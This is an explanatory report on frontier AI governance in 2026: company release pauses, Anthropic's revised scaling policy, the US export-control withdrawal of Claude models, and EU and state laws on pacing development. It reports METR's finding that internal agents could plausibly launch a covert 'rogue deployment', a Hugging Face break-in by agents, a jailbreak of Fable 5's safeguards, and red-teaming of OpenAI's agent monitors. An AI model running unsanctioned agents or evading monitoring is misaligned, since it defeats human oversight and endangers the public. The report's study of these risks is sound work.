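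OpenAI deserves some credit for these pauses. It delayed valuable work, and Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop, what to fix and when to start again. Astra came out 16 days after the company announced the August pause. The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop for a few weeks after a frightening incident, but much weaker evidence that it would stop for a year because of a test result.

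### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate protection. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the earlier policy, the company would pause if it could not put that protection in place before reaching the next level of capability. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one without a general promise to pause regardless of what competitors do.

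Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model crossed a threshold, which also made it harder to persuade others to act. Governments had done less than it had hoped. And no company could provide on its own some of the protection that might be needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had reported that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

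Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. The argument is serious, but Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because it thought the downsides of keeping it would probably become too great later.

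The current policy still includes promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as long as it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such a model, or close to one, have strong safety measures | Protection at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it matches them |
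| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" here means a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic does not promise to delay models below that threshold in the first two situations. The table also leaves out the case that worries Anthropic most, in which a close competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards. In that case, the company promises only to explain its reasoning and follow its own safety plans. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and wrote in the current version that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but outsiders can't hold it to that stated intention.

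OpenAI similarly allows itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so does not increase the overall level of risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. This condition is sensible but hard to check, because OpenAI would have to estimate what would happen both with and without its own release.

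Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, defended Anthropic's change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. An unnamed executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* gave a blunter reason, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

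In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Karnofsky is right about the text, but the old promise was useful mainly because people expected Anthropic to keep it when competition became intense. If a company drops a commitment as that moment approaches, others have little reason to rely on its next one.

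Anthropic credits the earlier policy with pushing the company to develop better filters against biological and chemical weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. It also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. A rule that makes a company prepare for a danger can therefore be useful even if the company never has to pause. But Anthropic changed the rule before anyone could find out whether it would also stop a release that was ready to earn money.

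### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited its decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

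Amodei argues that Anthropic should build advanced AI because refusing would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He wants Anthropic to show that a careful company can succeed, so that others compete with it on safety. By September he had concluded that all the leading companies, including his own, needed to slow down. He called the Hugging Face incident a warning to the whole industry because similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

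The critics and Amodei agree more than the statement suggests, because both think competition is pushing companies to move too fast. They disagree about whether Anthropic makes this better or worse. The spread of safety frameworks and early access for defenders partly supports Amodei's view that good practices spread. The critics can reply that Anthropic's strong models also push its competitors to hurry, and that the company gave up its firmest safety promise for competitive reasons. The signatures show that this criticism has wide support, but not which influence is larger.

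### Could outsiders work inside the companies?

To address the lack of outside scrutiny, Amodei mainly proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. They would have lasting access, much like employees, and would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its promises. They would also report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models, as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for its competitors.

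A short investigation at OpenAI suggests that the idea could work. For three weeks, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the control of AI systems, had deep access to test the company's monitoring of its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several gaps, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the work began. By August, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Permanent evaluators could check whether a company is still keeping its promises six months later. They might also have noticed Anthropic's accidental internet access sooner than Anthropic did.

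Their independence would need protection. METR receives free access to models from the companies it evaluates, and a company that dislikes a finding could make the next investigation harder. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers of its Risk Reports may have no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for their success. But the policy requires external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report but did not.

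Under Amodei's proposal, embedded evaluators could tell the public that a company had broken its rules, but they could not stop a training run or a release. They would also have little to enforce if the rules let the company continue at its own discretion. Bank supervisors are more powerful because they have government authority and a bank can't dismiss them. Amodei wants governments to require the other leading companies to accept evaluators too, because companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

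## Can a government stop a release?

A government can quickly stop the release of a hosted model if the developer is within its jurisdiction. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department got Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their launch. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners at the administration's request. Congress had not passed a law for either purpose. European Union law lets a regulator take a model off the market, while California and New York mostly require companies to publish their plans and report incidents.

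### The executive order of June 2

No US law required Anthropic to consult the government about who should get Claude Mythos Preview, but the White House intervened anyway. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House made a request that Anthropic could in theory have ignored. The White House had no specific authority to block a model and no stated threshold for doing so, but it had leverage because a refusal would damage its already poor relationship with Anthropic.

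On June 2, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set out a more regular procedure. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model early.

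The order also addressed the shortage of people to fix software flaws. It created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches, and it directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The order places the 30 days before the developer releases the model to its other trusted partners. PPC Land (2026), like many other outlets, instead described them as a review before public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage and includes no step for the government to approve the public launch.

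A May draft had allowed the government 90 days, Tech Policy Press reported, and some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines before companies can sell them. But both the draft and the final order state that nothing in them authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. According to an analysis in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without using an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress, and the courts would probably block any attempt without plausible statutory backing. The administration used an existing statute ten days after signing the order.

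### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg News, reported that Lutnick forbade the company to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the ban also covered foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic.

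Lutnick did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, but the ban took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described this as the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A company that already verified citizenship could have kept serving its American users, so a similar order might have a much smaller effect next time.

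The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled item ends up with someone the government did not approve, and Lutnick had decided that the safeguards were appropriate. Fable 5 remained restricted. The approved organizations therefore regained access to Mythos 5, which lacked cybersecurity safeguards, before the public regained access to Fable 5, which had them. This order makes sense if the government trusted its approved users more than it trusted Anthropic's classifiers.

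On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick confirmed the decision on X, Tristan Bove reported in Fortune's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, although it no longer needed a license to do so. The government therefore still had influence over who got the model after its formal order ended.

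Besides adding the new classifier, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, a share of its computing power for testing, and staff to work with the government's evaluators. Some of this continued work that had begun nearly two years earlier. Anthropic presented the promises as collaboration, but it made them at the end of a ban that the government could have reimposed.

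It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon researchers' method would score low on the first measure, because in Anthropic's tests even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. A shared scale might have given both sides something to discuss before June 12, though companies that want to keep their models on sale would have helped write it.

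### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's export office privately tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular item. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains why this was a poor fit. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people and organizations from certain countries, including China and Russia. But his letter covered nearly every foreign national and identified no military-intelligence use. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

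Whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model is a harder legal question. Under US rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But a deemed export has to involve a "release" of the technology, and people who use Fable 5 send requests and get answers without seeing the weights. In 2016 the export office explained that theoretical or potential access is not a release. It also treated cloud computing as a service that the export rules don't cover.

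The government's best reply is probably that distillation could eventually give a foreign laboratory much of what the weights would. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies use distillation. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes, with much work, reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules still exclude that version from deemed exports. It argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make a chatbot's answers a controlled release. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the existing rules, though it doesn't show that distillation is harmless.

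The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer from a model could count as controlled technology if it helps someone build a controlled item. That would avoid the dispute about release, but Lutnick's letter restricted whole models and did not identify any such answers. Sanctions law would not have been a much better basis for the restrictions. It covers some cloud services, but Congress has barred the government from using it to restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify.

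Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise called the action an unprecedented use of technology-transfer laws to control the mere use of a model. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) to ask whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade him to lift the ban. They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the law he cited. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export office, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

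On June 23 the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the ban. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left a judge very little time to decide whether they were legal. A short ban can achieve its purpose even if its legal basis is weak, because a company that ignores the order risks prosecution while it waits for a court to rule.

### The government's reasons and its critics

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5, but said they had given it only verbal evidence. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press story, traces the broader concern to Anthropic's warnings about Mythos in April. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed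 Amodei for alarming Washington by describing the model as, in Sacks's words, "a cyber weapon". Sacks accepted that there was some truth to the warning.

There is a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic had said in April that the public should not have these abilities without reliable safeguards, and three days after the launch someone reported a way around the safeguards. Officials could not have known immediately whether the method would lead to something worse. The UK AI Security Institute had also made progress toward a universal jailbreak before the launch, although there is no public evidence that this influenced Lutnick. If a jailbreak had exposed the full model, a pause of two or three weeks would have done little harm compared with a serious attack on a power grid or a bank.

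Security experts objected mainly that the method did not expose anything dangerous. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the ban had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. He also thought the ban would hurt the United States in its competition with China. If Stamos is right, leaving Fable 5 online would have added almost no risk. The ban also took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks.

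The experts had the better argument about the public evidence. Anthropic had an interest in the results of its own tests, but it named the models it had tested, and anyone with access could repeat the comparison. The government could have asked its own testers at CAISI to check the results before taking the model away from everyone. Anthropic says CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

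Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected more to how the government blocked the model than to blocking it at all. The government had no formal test or agreed threshold, and it acted only after customers had come to depend on the model. Its motives were also harder to judge because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war. With published criteria, outsiders could have checked whether the Commerce Department was treating Anthropic like any other developer.

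### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 20 partners

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, but it began with a limited preview instead. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had shown the government the models and its plans for them, and that officials had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. Ana Maria Constantin reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026) that the government had approved each of the roughly 20 partners individually. OpenAI, which did not publish the partners' names, wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, so it is unclear who made the final decision.

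OpenAI's own rules permitted a general release because GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself.

The government still had some reason for caution. On one test of exploit writing, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. Anthropic had treated that level of ability as too dangerous for general release, and it would have been odd for officials to worry about it at only one company. It is harder to explain why the preview covered the whole GPT-5.6 series. OpenAI described Terra, the middle model, as about as capable as GPT-5.5, which was already public, and had designed the smallest, Luna, to be fast and cheap.

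OpenAI cited no law that required it to limit the release, and the voluntary framework did not exist yet. The administration relied on a request, made soon after OpenAI saw Commerce use export controls against its closest competitor.

OpenAI complied, but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to a wider release within weeks. OpenAI also cited uncertainty about Sol's abilities in the announcement as a reason for releasing the model in phases. But the government's request was probably decisive, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the limited preview was "bad news" and had replaced a planned open launch.

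The Commerce Department cleared a broad release of GPT-5.6 by July 8, as Alina Maria Stan reported in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026). The executive order gives Commerce only a consulting role in designing the framework, and it gives nobody the job of clearing a public launch. But Commerce controls export licenses, which is probably why OpenAI waited for its approval.

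### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, thinks the government can stop a release. The group's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration now sets the standards for the strongest models, decides who gets them early, and decides when the public can have them. No single action created a licensing system, but Conner thinks the administration's actions together amount to one. He does not think OpenAI's cooperation was really voluntary, because the government had just shown what it could do to a company it disagreed with.

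The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, described the framework the same way and listed what outsiders still did not know: which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters for safety because the UK's AI Security Institute has provided some of the most useful independent tests of American models. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued to get information about the framework, as its writer Joe Allen explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government was still withholding that information in early November, according to "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing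 Framework" (The Information, November 2026).

Conner opposes the administration on much else, but people on the right have reached a similar conclusion. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the executive order had really created a mandatory system of approval before release, and that events had confirmed this.

The description fits June and July well. A licensing system needs a developer that must ask permission and an authority that can refuse it, and OpenAI acted as if both were in place. It is less clear whether the description fits the autumn. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to the US government for testing in October, before most customers could use it, but outsiders cannot tell whether Google needed permission to release it more widely. The government has not publicly refused a model since July, but because the rules are secret,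 a company might hold one back without the public learning why.

An ordinary licensing system would be better in some respects, because a company can read the criteria for a license, plan for them and appeal a refusal. Conner warns that under secret rules an administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other. He does not claim this has happened. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to let a president restrict a model temporarily. He wants such a power to come with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the decision.

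### What can the EU, California and New York do?

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator much clearer powers. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has that risk. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. They must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release it.

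Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had enforcement powers. It can demand documents, test a model and, where necessary, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million. Before August, the Commission had to rely more on persuasion. On June 1, almost two months after Mythos launched, it confirmed that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to the model.

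A power to recall models is useful only if the regulator hears about problems in time. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, finds that the law defines a "serious incident" for complete AI systems but not for the models inside them. A developer may therefore be unsure what to report about a model, and the Commission may not learn about a danger until someone else discovers it.

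California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on transparency. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new model, a report on it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives nobody the power to block a release.

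SB 53 makes companies' own promises partly enforceable, because California can penalize a large developer that breaks its published framework. For example, the state could penalize a developer that promised to stop at a certain threshold and then continued. The law would probably not have affected GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI followed its own procedure. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

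New York came closer to banning dangerous releases. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended version drops the prohibition and closely follows California's law. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

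| Law | Before release | After release | When a later model comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer notifies the Commission, tests the model and reduces risks | The Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall | The same duties apply to the new model |
| California SB 53 | The developer publishes a framework and a report on the model | The state gets incident reports and can seek penalties | The developer publishes a new report |
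| New York RAISE Act | The developer publishes a framework and a report on the model | As in California, with faster reporting | The developer publishes a new report |
| US export controls, as Commerce used them in June | Commerce can require a license | Commerce can cut off foreign users immediately | Probably needs a new letter, because the June one named two models |

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws, so the state rules may not last in their present form.

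None of the three AI laws lets an authority refuse an acceptable model because of what its successor might do. The EU's power to recall a model depends on that model's own risks, and the American states can only penalize a company for breaking its duties. A regulator that wanted to stop a dangerous series would have to wait until one model was dangerous enough by itself. Waiting avoids the weak predictions that make many slippery slope arguments unreliable, but it leaves the problem of ten small increases in risk largely to the companies, unless the regulator measures each new model against a fixed baseline.

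Computing thresholds also become less reliable as training becomes more efficient. Developers can build stronger models with fewer operations, so a new model below the limit may be as dangerous as an older one above it. The Commission can designate a model on other grounds even if it falls below 10^25 operations. The NSA's test avoids the problem by measuring hacking ability directly, but the public doesn't know what threshold the NSA has set.

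### Anthropic's bill and the nonprofits' lawsuit

When Anthropic switched off its models in June, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (The Next Web, October 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not require outside evaluators to have a license, and it would override some state laws.

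Under that standard, Commerce would almost certainly have lost in June, because a jailbreak that reveals only what weaker models can also provide is not an imminent catastrophe. The bill would give companies real protection against arbitrary bans. But it is hard to show that a harm is imminent when it may come months after the release, perhaps after other people have modified the model. The test suits hosted models best, since the government can go back to court when the evidence gets stronger. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the government may not have enough evidence until after they are published, when they can no longer be recalled.

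Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic, which wrote the proposal, has a legitimate complaint about how the government treated it, but it also has a commercial interest in making models hard to block. That is a reason to examine its proposed standard closely. The company said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough." The bill is still a proposal with no legal force.

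Neither Congress nor the states have blocked further development of the most advanced models, but several nonprofits have asked a court to do so. On November 12, Public Citizen and other groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development" (Claims Journal, November 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

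The companies can't easily dismiss these warnings, because their own chief executives have described the danger in public. But the warnings are predictions, and the plaintiffs also have to show that the companies are breaking the law now. Private plaintiffs under California's main unfair competition law generally have to show that they have lost money or property, which is hard when the harm is a future catastrophe. A judge may also hesitate to halt a whole line of research without instructions from lawmakers. The suit was just over three weeks old in early December, and the companies could continue their work while it was pending. An order against all five would go much further than the Commerce Department did in June, since it would cover training as well as release.

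### What does a power over release miss?

A government's power over release works best on a model that runs on a domestic company's servers. Anthropic's users lost Fable 5 within hours of the letter, and the government could restore access just as easily once it was satisfied. Because such a decision can be reversed, a mistake does less harm, although customers who had built products on the model still had to find a replacement.

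The US government has much less influence over foreign developers than over American ones. The administration left open models out of its framework, and Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. A voluntary arrangement depends on the developer wanting good relations with the government. The EU has somewhat more influence because its rules cover any company, including a Chinese company, that offers a model on its market. It can threaten that company's European business, but it can't prevent a release elsewhere.

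Neither a government nor a developer can recall downloaded weights. A government could forbid domestic companies to host the model, but it would have to find and stop each private user separately. Joe Khawam argues in Lawfare's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The best time to act is probably before publication, while one company still has the only copies.

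American law makes it hard for the government to stop a release. The export rules exempt software that has been made widely available, which may protect published weights better than hosted models. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026), Jack Thorlin writes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment, but Ben Vagle, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), advises Congress to build protections for speech into any licensing system anyway. The government may therefore find it harder to stop a release of open weights, which nobody can reverse, than the release of a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw.

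The power to stop a release also does little to restrict models that a company uses only internally. The June ban did cover Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law treats foreigners the same wherever they are. But their American colleagues could legally keep using both models, including to build the next one.

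## Would limits on the pace of development work better?

Limits on the pace of development could close the largest gap in release controls, which is that a company can use a withheld model to build a stronger one. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. Because it applies to training and research inside a company, it could slow a whole series of models, including those the public never sees. But even people with unusual access to a company struggle to measure how fast its models are improving, whereas anyone can tell whether a model is on sale. A company that slows down alone may also be overtaken.

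### What do companies do with models they withhold?

The internal model in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows that a company's releases may reveal little about its progress. On the test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, more than the newer Mythos 5. The internal model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, did clearly better than both, but anyone who followed only the models that customers could use might have concluded that progress had stalled. thezvi lists several plausible reasons for not releasing Model 2: it might be specialized for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help other developers advance, in which case withholding it would have slowed Anthropic's competitors but not Anthropic.

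Internal use can also be dangerous in itself. Earlier in 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

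METR then examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. They compared the company's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

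| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analyzed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, other causes would account for an increase to about 1.2 times its old speed, and AI for the rest. All these figures concern well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than most real work. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

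The result matters because doubling the speed of progress is one of the conditions for crossing Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company wrote that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

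METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has crossed it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so a company that wants to stay below the threshold can easily find a reasonable estimate that puts it there.

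The public cannot settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the company wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That is a fair reason, and it would complicate any outside check on pace, because the details that would prove how fast a company is moving may also help its rivals speed up.

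### Who wants a slower pace?

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow down, which someone can want without thinking it should be used yet.

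Amodei went further on September 12, when he proposed that companies slow down now. He cited the acceleration of AI research and the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of AI agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. Amodei had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He now thinks that spending an extra year or two on safety research with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

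His plan begins with placing outside evaluators in each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The agreement between companies would need government help because some of the coordination would be legally difficult. Competition law, for example, generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

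The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft expressed support within hours, according to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington then called the idea a hoax. Yet *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Amodei's first one.

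In that second essay, published on November 30, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks when training or internal use begins, and again at release. The government or licensed testers could block a release or an internal training run. The law would also require embedded evaluators, impose a waiting period before a new model could improve its successors, and set capability thresholds that a company could not pass without matching progress on safety.

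This is much stricter than the bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress six weeks earlier, which would have required the government to convince a court before blocking a model. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. But the essay is an outline, and Anthropic has yet to show that it would support the same powers in a bill.

### How would the waiting period work?

Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to improve the next generation of AI models. Amodei treats it as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involved or able to understand the process. He thinks AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it. He uses the waiting period to draw a line between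 the two ends.

Anthropic has adopted a short version of the rule as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's commitment and the proposal for a law.

The clock starts when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, whether or not it plans to release the model. Somebody therefore has to decide which models count and when training ends. The proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by making many small improvements. A company can also keep improving a model in post-training, and its staff may be able to use early versions before the final one is ready, so an effective rule would have to cover those versions too.

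For the next 14 days, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work, and it can continue capabilities research with older models. Safety and capabilities research also overlap. For example, a way of making a model follow instructions more reliably would make it both safer and more useful.

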